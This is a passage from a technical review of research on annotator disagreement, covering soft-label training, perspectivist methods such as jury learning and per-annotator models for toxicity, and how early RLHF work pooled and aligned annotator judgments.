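$$\frac{-6\log q_{\text{cat}} - 3\log q_{\text{dog}} - \log q_{\text{frog}}}{10} = -0.6\log q_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\log q_{\text{dog}} - 0.1\log q_{\text{frog}}$$

which is the soft-label loss. De Marneffe and colleagues had therefore used the same objective in 2012.

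With two possible answers, the formula is also the average Bradley-Terry loss for a group of annotators who compare the same two responses. An ordinary reward model trained on all their votes therefore learns, in effect, from soft labels, but it still gives each response a single score. A distributional reward model needs more than soft labels, which describe how people divide among answers but not how strongly each of them likes a response.

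### Shares or single votes

A classifier can also train on one randomly drawn vote per image, with a fresh draw on each pass through the data. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove that this has the same expected loss as training on the vote shares. The random draws only add noise, because the photo may count as a dog on one pass and a frog on another. In their formula, the added noise is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of votes for class $k$. This is 0.54 for the 60/30/10 photo and zero for a photo on which everyone agrees.

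In May 2026, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared training on random votes, vote shares, and majority labels using CIFAR-10H. On unseen images, the average loss against the human votes was 0.505 with random votes, 0.510 with vote shares, and 0.728 with majority labels. The difference between the first two was well within the variation between training runs. When they shuffled the vote distributions among the images, accuracy dropped to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories. The classifier therefore has to learn which images are doubtful rather than hedge on all of them.

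Training on single random votes seemed to work better than training on vote shares when each image had few votes. With five votes per image, the loss was 0.560 for single votes and 0.586 for shares. Single votes also had a lower loss at 10, 25 and 50 votes, but each comparison used five training runs, too few for any one difference to be significant after correction for multiple tests. The loss with shares rose between 25 and 50 votes, so chance probably affected the results considerably.

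### Are the gains due to disagreement?

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image classifier on gold labels and on soft labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set chosen to be quite different, with zebras in place of horses, for example. The loss improved more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on the first set and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the second, mostly because the classifiers were less confident when they were wrong.

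Some of that improvement may come from softening labels in any way. Mixup, a standard technique, blends pairs of images and their labels without using human disagreement. For one classifier, DenseNet, mixup cut the loss against human votes from 0.59 to 0.36, and human soft labels cut it to 0.32. For another, PyramidNet, mixup cut the loss only from 0.51 to 0.49, while human soft labels cut it to 0.28. How much human soft labels improve on mixup therefore depends on the classifier.

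Collecting fifty judgments per image also corrects wrong gold labels, as the headphones example shows for text, and a classifier may benefit from the corrections alone. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this effect from that of training on the distribution of labels. They had 480 people relabel handwritten digits and a second set of deliberately ambiguous digits, which software had generated by blending two numerals. About six people judged each image, saying for each of the ten digits whether the image could show it or whether they were unsure.

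For the ambiguous digits, the original labels were themselves distributions, produced by another model. The human majority disagreed with the model's top answer on about a third of these images. Pavlovic and colleagues then trained the same classifier three ways, and tested it on images that had divided the annotators:

| Training labels | Accuracy (%) | Divergence from human votes |
|---|---:|---:|
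| Model-generated distribution | 56.3 | 1.61 |
| New human majority | 60.7 | 0.91 |
| Human soft label | 65.1 | 0.48 |

Correcting the labels and keeping the disagreement each added 4.4 points of accuracy. On ambiguous digits that all the annotators read the same way, correction added 14.8 points, while keeping the disagreement added 4.0. The larger benefit of soft labels was that classifiers matched human uncertainty better, and six judgments per image were enough to achieve this. Classifiers trained on model-generated distributions fitted those distributions well, but their confidence was almost unrelated to human uncertainty. These were small networks classifying single digits, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming the same pattern for language.

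### Keeping the gold label as well

NLP researchers often wanted to use the information in annotators' votes while keeping the gold label. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the gold label as its main task and the soft label as an auxiliary task. The tasks shared most of the network but had separate final layers, and training minimized the sum of their losses. A mistake that some annotators had also made produced a lower total loss than one that no annotator had made. Plank and Hovy, who both worked on this paper, had pursued the same goal in 2014 with a table of commonly confused tags.

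Fornaciari and colleagues tried three losses for the auxiliary task: cross-entropy, Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the same divergence with the two distributions swapped. The same prediction minimizes the first two. The swapped version penalizes a network for giving probability to answers that few annotators chose, so it favors popular answers.

The auxiliary task raised accuracy on part-of-speech tagging from 85.7% to as much as 86.8%, and on a separate set of tweets from 85.8% to 86.3%. In a stemming task, where the network predicts whether a proposed stem belongs to a word, accuracy rose from 73.6% to as much as 77.1%. The gold labels in these datasets differed from the majority votes, so the votes might have helped only by providing a second set of labels. Fornaciari and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, training on majority votes instead of gold labels, and the auxiliary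 task still improved accuracy on every task.

The method always improved accuracy but not always F1, though they report that it always helped. On stemming, F1 fell with two of the three losses in the first experiment and with all three in the second. They did not score the predicted distributions, because there was no accepted way to do it. They used soft labels to help train software that would still give a single answer.

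*Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey by largely the same group, compared the main training methods across NLP and image datasets. When a dataset had many judgments per item from good annotators, training directly on soft labels beat training on gold or merged labels, whether the test scored the top answer or the whole distribution. With fewer or worse judgments, combining gold and soft labels generally gave the best top answers. The ranking of the methods also depended heavily on the score used. The early RLHF datasets were poor candidates for soft labels because they had few judgments per item. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT, for example, were judged by only one contractor each.

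### How to score a predicted distribution

A shared task, in which many teams build systems for the same data and the organizers score them all, offered a way to agree on a measure. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) organized the first on learning with disagreements, *SemEval-2021 Task 12*, which included language and image datasets. A second edition in 2023 focused on subjective judgments, such as whether a text is offensive. Both editions scored predicted distributions by cross-entropy.

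Cross-entropy can work well for training, but it is awkward as an evaluation score. A perfect prediction gets 0.90 on the 60/30/10 photo and 0 on a unanimous one, so a system's average depends partly on how much annotators disagree about the test items. The loss also has no upper limit, so one confident but wrong prediction can outweigh many good ones.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the overview of the third edition, replaced it with two distances that are zero for a perfect prediction. For answers with no natural order, the organizers used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. For ratings on a scale, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

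Suppose annotators rate a text's sarcasm, and 60% choose 1, 30% choose 2 and 10% choose 3. One system predicts 50/40/10 and another predicts 50/30/20. Both predictions have a Manhattan distance of 0.2 from the annotators' ratings. The first puts a tenth of the probability on 2 instead of 1, for a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. The second puts that tenth on 3, for a Wasserstein distance of 0.2, which makes sense because 3 is further from 1 than 2 is.

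The 2025 edition also had a second track, in which systems predicted how each annotator would label an item. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, describes the two tracks as the established approaches to unmerged data. The second track covers information that soft labels omit, since a system can predict every vote share correctly without predicting who cast which vote.

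### Language models as predictors of disagreement

Large language models are trained on text that includes a huge number of arguments, so they might estimate how people's answers will split without being trained for that task. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters what percentage of annotators would choose a given answer. The questions covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion, and HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several annotators compared the same chatbot responses.

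They were particularly interested in reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. They compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and smaller models derived from it with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On items where the minority made up between a third and a half of annotators, the reasoning models came closer to the real split in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Having them reason for longer did not significantly help.

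The table shows the average distance between predicted and real shares on these contested items when the prompt contained no sample answers. The last column is for ModernBERT, a small language model that Ni and colleagues trained on human vote shares.

| Dataset | Chat model, immediate answer | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model | ModernBERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
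| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

Chat models did better on all five datasets when they worked step by step, so reasoning itself was not the problem. The reasoning models did worse than these step-by-step chat models on all five, but on four they beat chat models that answered immediately. Most of that advantage disappeared once the prompt included sample answers. The damage was specific to contested items, since on randomly chosen items, where people mostly agree, the reasoning models came slightly closer to the real shares in 62% of comparisons.

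Ni and colleagues read 40 items where DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model's response took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with one right answer could plausibly produce the reasoning model's tendency, but only the largest of the reasoning models had been trained that way directly. The smaller ones had been trained to imitate its output.

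None of the large models did well on these items. Always guessing 50% would give an error of at most 0.167, because every real share lies between one third and two thirds, and all the language-model averages in the table are worse than that. ModernBERT's good score on these contested items probably comes from guessing near the middle, because on a random sample of HelpSteer2 the correlation between its predicted disagreement and the real disagreement was only 0.003. The best correlation from any large model on that sample was 0.23, which is still weak.

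The probabilities of newer models also contain useful information. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each label on 3,575 news sentences, with reasoning switched off. Five people had judged whether each sentence was factual, opinionated or mixed. Sonnet 5's probabilities had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.130 from the human votes, compared with 0.259 for its top answer alone. The other two models improved similarly, as did all three on a set of social media comments. Some improvement is expected, because a single label can't match a divided vote and some hedging will usually bring a prediction closer. But within two of the three news categories, the models also tended to be more confident where more of the annotators agreed with them, which indiscriminate hedging would not produce.

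## Modelling individual annotators and groups, 2021 to 2026

A model trained on soft labels can predict that 40% of annotators will call a comment toxic, but not which ones. That omission matters much more for an insult aimed at a particular group than for a blurry photo, because the 40% who call the insult toxic may include nearly everyone in that group. From about 2021, researchers working on toxicity and hate speech began to predict how particular annotators and groups would answer.

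### Who finds a comment toxic

In 2021 Kumar and colleagues published a dataset of 107,620 social media comments rated by 17,280 people. Five annotators rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and they also reported their race, gender, age, education, politics and religion. If any rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier estimate that a toxicity classifier's score dropped from 0.95 to 0.73, on a common measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, once the evaluation took account of annotators outside the majority.

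Some of the disagreement depends on who the annotators are. Kumar and colleagues found that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate comments as toxic. Patton and colleagues (2019) found that graduate students labeled gang-related tweets differently from people in the communities the tweets discussed.

Annotators' labels also vary with their beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, studied this partly through an experiment with 641 annotators and only 15 posts. According to the summary by Creangă and Dinu (2024) in *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews*, annotators with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to label African American English as toxic and less likely to see harm in anti-Black language. The dissenters on a comment may therefore be the people who understand it best or people whose judgment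 a developer has good reason to distrust, and a vote share does not distinguish between them.

In 2023 Lora Aroyo, one of the creators of CrowdTruth, and her colleagues introduced DICES, a dataset in which many annotators of known backgrounds rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations. Among work that predates the first distributional reward models, DICES is one of the closest links between annotator disagreement research and chatbots, although its annotators did not choose between responses.

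### Weak and strong perspectivism

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) made the general case for keeping each annotator's judgments. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published a paper with the same title in 2023 at AAAI, a large AI conference.

Basile and colleagues distinguish weak and strong perspectivism. Under weak perspectivism, a team collects many judgments but still reduces them to one label, for example by discussion or by a vote weighted by reliability. Under strong perspectivism, the team keeps all the judgments through training and testing. The boundary is a little unclear. In 2012, for example, de Marneffe and colleagues repeated each item once per vote. Basile and colleagues call this the easiest form of strong perspectivism, but their own summary of methods lists it as weak.

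The argument extends beyond matters of taste. One study of pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides, for instance, found a kappa of only 0.25. Basile and colleagues expect that keeping the separate judgments will improve predictions, reveal borderline cases and stop software from presenting a majority's opinion as fact. They acknowledge that this costs more, fits poorly with standard training methods and leaves no agreed answer to test against.

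Their research agenda lists ten ideas for future work. The last is that annotators could rank the possible labels or state their confidence, and researchers could then borrow methods from computational social choice theory. Perspectivists had therefore noticed the connection to voting theory two years before the first distributional reward models.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all be right. For example, if someone is asked whether everything is OK and replies, "I'm just mad at my agent," annotators can reasonably take that as a yes or a no. Plank also found that research on the subject was split among at least three groups with little overlap, working on subjective tasks, natural language inference, and language and images together. With so little overlap within NLP, people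 building reward models could easily have missed all of this work.

### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

Whether a team should want annotators to disagree depends on what the data is for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people what they think, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a belief written down in the guidelines. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive annotation. They argue that most NLP datasets do neither properly, so the labels don't provide a usable survey of opinion or apply a policy consistently.

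To show the difference, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful, and another applied detailed guidelines. A control group got the same question as the guidelines group and a short definition of hate speech, but no further guidance. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

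| Instructions | Average agreement (%) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Personal opinion | 73.90 | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.72 | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.50 | 0.15 |

The kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, which is close to the observed 74%. The short definition did not help, and people who had only that seem to have relied on their own opinions. The detailed guidelines nearly eliminated the disagreement.

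Aroyo and Welty had objected to this effect because strict rules make people give answers they may not believe. Röttger and colleagues consider it legitimate as long as the team chooses it openly, because outsiders can then read the guidelines and challenge the belief behind them. But people outside the majority may have no part in deciding which belief to write down.

### One output per annotator

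Majority-vote labels can be inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose two groups of annotators label different posts containing the same phrase, and most of the first group find the phrase hateful while most of the second do not. A classifier trained on the resulting gold labels gets contradictory evidence about whether the phrase is hateful.

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a model to predict each annotator's labels separately and took a vote only at the end. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, by the same three researchers, showed that the majority vote on disgust matched some annotators' labels poorly.

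Their classifier uses BERT to turn a post into a list of 768 numbers. An ordinary classifier has one output layer that converts those numbers into a prediction, whereas theirs has one output layer per annotator. Most annotators have not seen most posts, so the loss for post $i$ counts only the set $A_i$ of annotators who labeled it:

$$L_i = -\sum_{j \in A_i} \log q_j(y_{ij})$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ chose, and $q_j(y_{ij})$ is the probability that $j$'s output layer assigned to it. Training on each label also updates the shared BERT model, so an annotator's layer benefits from posts that only other people labeled. For a new post, the classifier predicts each annotator's label and takes the majority.

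Davani and colleagues tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with 18 annotators and about three labels per post. They compared it with a classifier trained on majority votes, a separate model for each annotator, and a model whose single output layer predicts all the annotators' labels together.

| Method | F1 on majority vote | F1 on individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
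|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority votes only | 57.32 | – | 20.5 |
| Separate model per annotator | 53.54 | 60.94 | 158.4 |
| One output layer for everyone | 56.94 | 60.65 | 22.8 |
| One output layer per annotator | 59.49 | 63.20 | 22.3 |

Separate models were the worst at predicting the majority vote, probably because some annotators had labeled too few posts to train a model of their own. Separate output layers did best and took barely longer to train than the ordinary classifier.

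The results on emotions were weaker. With 82 annotators and six emotions, separate output layers beat the majority-trained classifier only on joy and sadness. When Davani and colleagues dropped the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, separate layers did better on four of the six emotions, but each gain was less than one point and the ranges across repeated runs largely overlapped. For a team that only wants to predict the majority vote, the two methods are roughly equally good.

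The separate predictions are more useful for estimating disagreement. Davani and colleagues multiplied the share of predicted yeses by the share of predicted noes, which gives 0 when all the predictions agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. On the Gab posts, this number tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a classifier's uncertainty. The number averaged 0.049 when the predicted majority was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a moderation team could use it to decide which posts a person should check. But a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement tracked it about as well, so estimating disagreement doesn't require a model of each person unless the aim is to predict who will disagree.

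### Choosing the jury

A website can't act on a prediction that 60% of annotators will find a comment toxic until it decides whose opinion counts. Jury learning, the method that Gordon and colleagues developed at Stanford and Apple, makes that decision explicit. It works as follows:

1. The system predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the comment. It combines a representation of the text with learned representations of the annotator and of the groups the annotator belongs to. The design comes from recommender systems, which predict what you will think of a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes.
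2. The user fills 12 jury seats by specifying characteristics, such as six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any background.
3. The system draws annotators who fit the seats and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this 100 times with different draws and takes the median of the 100 averages. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic.

The user can also ask what change to the jury would reverse a verdict. Suppose a comment's average predicted rating is 0.80 among men and 1.15 among women. A jury of six men and six women averages 0.975, so the comment stays up. Replacing one man with a woman raises the average to (5 × 0.80 + 7 × 1.15) / 12, or about 1.004, and the comment comes down. A verdict that changing one juror would reverse is a good candidate for human review.

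On comments held out from training, an ordinary classifier's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by an average of 0.90 points on the scale from 0 to 4. Jury learning reduced the average error to 0.61. A version given the annotators' groups but not their identities had an average error of 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The ordinary classifier was also much worse for some groups than for others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. With jury learning, those errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

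Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to design juries, and analyzed 16 of them. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. The juries changed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on divisive comments. Some of these changes may be due to the juries' different, more accurate model rather than the moderators' choices, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

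Jury learning is closer to a distributional reward model than any earlier NLP work. Its predicted ratings form a distribution of scores for a comment, with each score tied to a particular annotator. Turning it into a reward model would mainly require replacing comments with chatbot responses and toxicity with quality. But jury learning requires a record of which annotator gave each rating, and developers of reward models usually pooled their data anonymously.

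The method does not ensure a good jury. Gordon and colleagues point out that a user who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a company might blame the jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. They recommend that companies publish the composition of their juries so that people can object to it.

### Predicting the view of the people a text targets

Jury learning leaves the user to work out whose opinion is relevant. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) automated this step for hate speech. They argued that members of the group a text targets are usually well placed to judge it, since they would suffer the harm and probably know more about it.

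The system has two models. One generates a list of the groups a text targets. The other takes the text and a description of an annotator, such as a straight, White, politically independent woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree, and predicts that person's rating. The description can also include survey answers, such as whether she has seen toxic comments and whether she considers them a problem. For a new text, the system identifies the target group and then predicts the ratings of annotators who belong to it.

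On 100 comments the researchers checked by hand, the first model identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least partly the right ones 81%. The full system's average error in predicting the mean rating among target group members was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. It also better predicted how much members of the same group would differ, which should help keep developers from treating a group as if it had one opinion.

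Fleisig, Abebe and Klein used the same dataset as Gordon and colleagues, so the average errors for individual ratings are roughly comparable:

| What the model knows about the annotator | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig, Abebe and Klein |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | – | 0.69 |
| Demographics and an ID number | 0.61 | 0.85 |

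Annotator ID numbers greatly improved jury learning's predictions but made Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's worse. These researchers suspect that their language model can use a description in words but learns little from an arbitrary number. Jury learning uses a recommender system, which is built to learn from such numbers.

They present the survey questions as a way to avoid tracking individuals, but this is only partly convincing. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of demographics and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a full description nearly identifies a person. A shorter questionnaire is better for privacy. Using only an annotator's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem gave an error of 0.79, the same as using the full demographics.

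### How much demographics explain

If demographic categories predict people's judgments poorly, a jury chosen by demographics may not represent the views its designer intended. In a 2024 critique, Fleisig and colleagues collect evidence of this problem. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each taken alone, did not effectively predict disagreement about hate speech. Biester and colleagues (2022) found no significant gender differences on several tasks.

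The results of Fleisig, Abebe and Klein support the same conclusion. When they gave their model the text and only the annotator's race, its error was 0.88, no better than with the text alone. With only gender, the error was 1.0. With only the annotator's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, it was 0.87, about the same as with race. These details were useful mainly in combination.

One reply is to model individuals and use demographics only to choose among them, as jury learning does. Its larger gain came from information about individuals, and its interface shows how much members of a group differ. Another reply is to ask annotators more relevant questions. Miceli and Posada (2022), cited by Fleisig and colleagues, describe Venezuelan image labelers whose "errors" actually reflected differences between Spanish and English that standard demographic questions would not have revealed.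 The translation of a word covered a slightly different set of objects.

Fleisig and colleagues also argue for recruiting people from many backgrounds even if demographics predict little, because people affected by a system should be heard whether or not they disagree. This fairness argument seems right, but it doesn't make group membership a better predictor.

### Error or a different view

A model of an individual annotator reproduces that person's mistakes along with their opinions, and accurate predictions do not show which is which. An annotator who clicks "not hateful" on everything to finish sooner is very easy to predict, while one who weighs each case carefully may be hard to predict.

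Röttger and colleagues note that descriptive annotation makes it harder to separate subjectivity from error, because a team that asks for opinions has no correct answer to check them against. Prescriptive annotation avoids this difficulty by treating any departure from the guidelines as a mistake or as a sign that the guidelines are unclear. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem and ask when it is possible at all.

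Teams can include items on which no reasonable person would disagree, as in ChaosNLI, or check how long annotators take. These checks catch annotators who pay no attention, but not the occasional mistakes of attentive ones.

Creangă and Dinu propose that annotators write a reason for each label and later review their labels against those reasons. This could catch slips and would also show when two people chose the same label for incompatible reasons. They knew of no public dataset with such reasons, so they could not test the idea. Instead, they tested whether it helps to model two annotators separately, using 290 posts that a liberal man and a moderately conservative woman had both labeled. F1 rose from 0.30 with merged labels to 0.36 with two models. It reached 0.38 when the models also received the annotators' backgrounds, but two people are far too few to show that backgrounds help.

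Annotators also sometimes contradict themselves. If someone calls a comment toxic on Monday and harmless on Friday, at least one of those labels does not reflect a stable opinion. In 2021, Gordon and colleagues estimated how consistent annotators are with themselves, in order to separate stable opinions from noise. Even after they allowed for noise, more than a third of annotators on average disagreed with any given judgment that a comment was toxic, so inconsistency explains some of the disagreement about toxicity but leaves much of it unexplained.

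Annotators may also differ because they imagine different uses for their labels. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues (2023), who asked some people whether an outfit had certain features and others whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the banned features, presumably because someone might be punished for breaking the code. If a task doesn't explain what the labels are for, some annotators will think about consequences and others won't, and a model trained on their labels will represent the difference as one of personality.

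### Testing against the majority anyway

Plank observed in 2022 that most papers introducing methods for human label variation still tested them against gold labels, and Fleisig and colleagues made the same criticism in 2024. Davani and colleagues' main comparison, for example, scores their method partly on how well it recovers the majority vote. Such a test does not measure how well a method represents the minority.

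Fleisig and colleagues believe the habit persists because most software still has to give one answer, and nobody has a good measure of that answer's quality except its closeness to the majority label. A moderation system, for example, must either remove a comment or leave it up.

The newer methods do not always do better when tested on individual labels either. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio, 2025) points out that most annotators agree on a large share of the items in existing datasets. On those items, a model that predicts one label for everybody has an easier task and is usually right, so it sometimes beats models of individuals.

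### Learning about one annotator from others

Most annotators label only a few items, so researchers have looked for ways to learn about each annotator from others who label similarly. In *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) compared the main designs on judgments of arguments, including whether German citizens' proposals about traffic planning were concrete and whether a conclusion was valid or merely repeated its premise. The designs ranged from a single majority model to a fully separate model for each annotator, with Davani and colleagues' separate output layers and several recommender systems in between.

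The recommender systems did best. Compared with the majority model, they raised the average F1 on individual annotators' labels by up to 4 points for concreteness, 18 for validity and 19 for novelty. But each dataset had only five annotators, and recommender systems usually find patterns among thousands of users.

Ignatev and colleagues concentrated on the number of parameters. Training a full copy of a language model for each annotator is wasteful, so they left the original model unchanged and trained a small second network, a hypernetwork, to produce an adjustment for each person. If $W$ is the table of weights in one layer, annotator $i$ gets

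$$W_i = W + B_i A_i$$

where $B_i$ and $A_i$ are thin tables that the hypernetwork generates from the annotator's ID and the layer's number. For a layer with 768 × 768 weights, tables of width 2 contain 3,072 numbers in total, compared with 589,824 for the whole layer. The method was competitive with two specialized designs on hate speech and toxicity while training considerably fewer parameters. Ignatev and colleagues also found it sensitive to its training settings. With poor ones, it learned only to repeat the majority label.

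A simpler option is to model clusters of like-minded people. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with one another, without relying on demographics, and trains on one label per cluster. This outperformed both majority voting and models of individual annotators, and it needs only one model or output per cluster.

Teams can also collect several labels only for the items that need them. To find these items, Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023) used active learning, in which a partly trained model helps choose what to label next. They looked for items where the model's uncertainty differs most from the disagreement they expect among people. If the model is confident but people would probably disagree, the item is worth several labels, whereas an item everybody would agree on may need only one.

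### The people these models predict worst

Researchers modeled individual annotators largely to represent people whose views a majority vote leaves out. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models do this, using 46 English datasets and 15 algorithms, including separate output layers, recommender systems and, for comparison, simple averages.

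They gave every annotator a disagreement score by calculating, for each text the person had rated, the share of other annotators who chose a different rating, then averaging those shares. Someone who differed from three of four others on one text and one of four on another would score 0.5. They also measured how few texts each person had rated. They then used a regression to estimate how both measures related to prediction error, adjusting for how hard each dataset was for each algorithm.

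The algorithms predicted dissenters' ratings less accurately. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared rating range (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), or about 250 on a scale from 0 to 100. The result held whichever family of algorithms was left out, so no single design was responsible.

Lowmanstone and colleagues found that the amount of data per person mattered much less than they had expected. The corresponding estimate for having rated fewer texts was 0.001, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.003, so any effect is probably small compared with that of disagreement. This is surprising given Davani and colleagues' trouble with annotators who had few labels. However, Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people rather than removing data from the same person, so their result does not prove that additional labels are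 useless.

There are at least two possible explanations for the poor predictions. The models may rely too much on the majority's labels when they predict how an unusual annotator will respond. Or some of the dissenters may have been careless, in which case no model could predict their labels well. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the datasets' creators to remove bad labels, so they can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

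Their finding is compatible with jury learning's better results for demographic groups. Gordon and colleagues nearly closed the gap in error between Black and Asian annotators, but a person in a well-modeled group can still hold opinions that few of its members share.

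## How RLHF and safety research handled many annotators, 2017 to 2023

While NLP researchers were learning to predict who would find a comment hateful, the developers of RLHF trained a single reward model on the pooled choices of all their annotators. They knew the annotators disagreed, and most measured how often. Some wrote candidly about whose preferences they were teaching their models, but the reward models contained no information about who had disagreed or why.

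### One human in theory, several in practice

RLHF with modern neural networks began on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) paid contractors to watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better clip. They worked from a task description of one or two sentences and usually chose within five seconds.

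Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which one robot tries to serve one human without being given that human's goals. In practice, several contractors could work on the same training run, and the researchers labeled some tasks themselves. The main text gives no agreement rate, but it lists inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason human feedback often worked slightly worse on Atari than simulated feedback based on the game's score.

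The loss function Christiano and colleagues used could have represented a split vote among annotators. Each comparison had two weights that added up to 1, as in the soft-label loss for two answers, so weights of 0.7 and 0.3 could have represented a vote of seven to three. But they used the weights only to record one person's answer, with 1 and 0 for a clear choice and 0.5 each for a tie.

They treated unexpected choices as mistakes. Their reward model assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability $P$ of choosing clip 1 is not the Bradley-Terry value $\sigma(\Delta)$ but

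$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$$

where $\Delta$ is the score gap. Suppose clip 1 scores 10 points higher and a contractor picks clip 2. The ordinary loss is about 10, and the adjusted loss is about 3, so one slip can't distort the scores much. The adjustment also weakens the influence of anyone who really does prefer clip 2. That was reasonable for most of these tasks, because the researchers knew the true score and someone who preferred the worse clip was usually just wrong.

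Christiano and colleagues also trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. RLHF therefore used a spread of predicted rewards from the start, but as a measure of gaps in what the models had learned, not of disagreement among annotators.

### Training annotators to agree with researchers

Annotator disagreement became a practical problem when OpenAI applied RLHF to language. In a 2019 project, annotators preferred summaries that copied sentences from the original, but the researchers thought many of these summaries were poor. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the team therefore worked hard to bring the annotators' and researchers' judgments together. The team defined the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments" and hired annotators because the researchers didn't have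 time to make all the comparisons themselves.

New annotators practiced on shared examples, some of which included the researchers' own choice of summary and their reasons for it. The team kept annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, discussed difficult cases with them in a chat room, and fired the weakest performers.

Usually only one annotator judged each pair of summaries, because the team wanted as many comparisons as possible. But 10% to 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool, and annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training comparisons that more than one of them judged. Taking the most common answer from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one large set of comparisons.

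These numbers fit the idea of one right answer surprisingly well. Suppose every pair has a better summary, which a researcher picks 84% of the time and an annotator 82% of the time, with independent errors:

| Who is compared | Expected agreement (%) | Reported agreement (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two researchers | 73 | 73 |
| One annotator and one researcher | 72 | 72 |
| Two annotators | 71 | 72 |
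| Majority of three annotators and one researcher | 78 | 77 |

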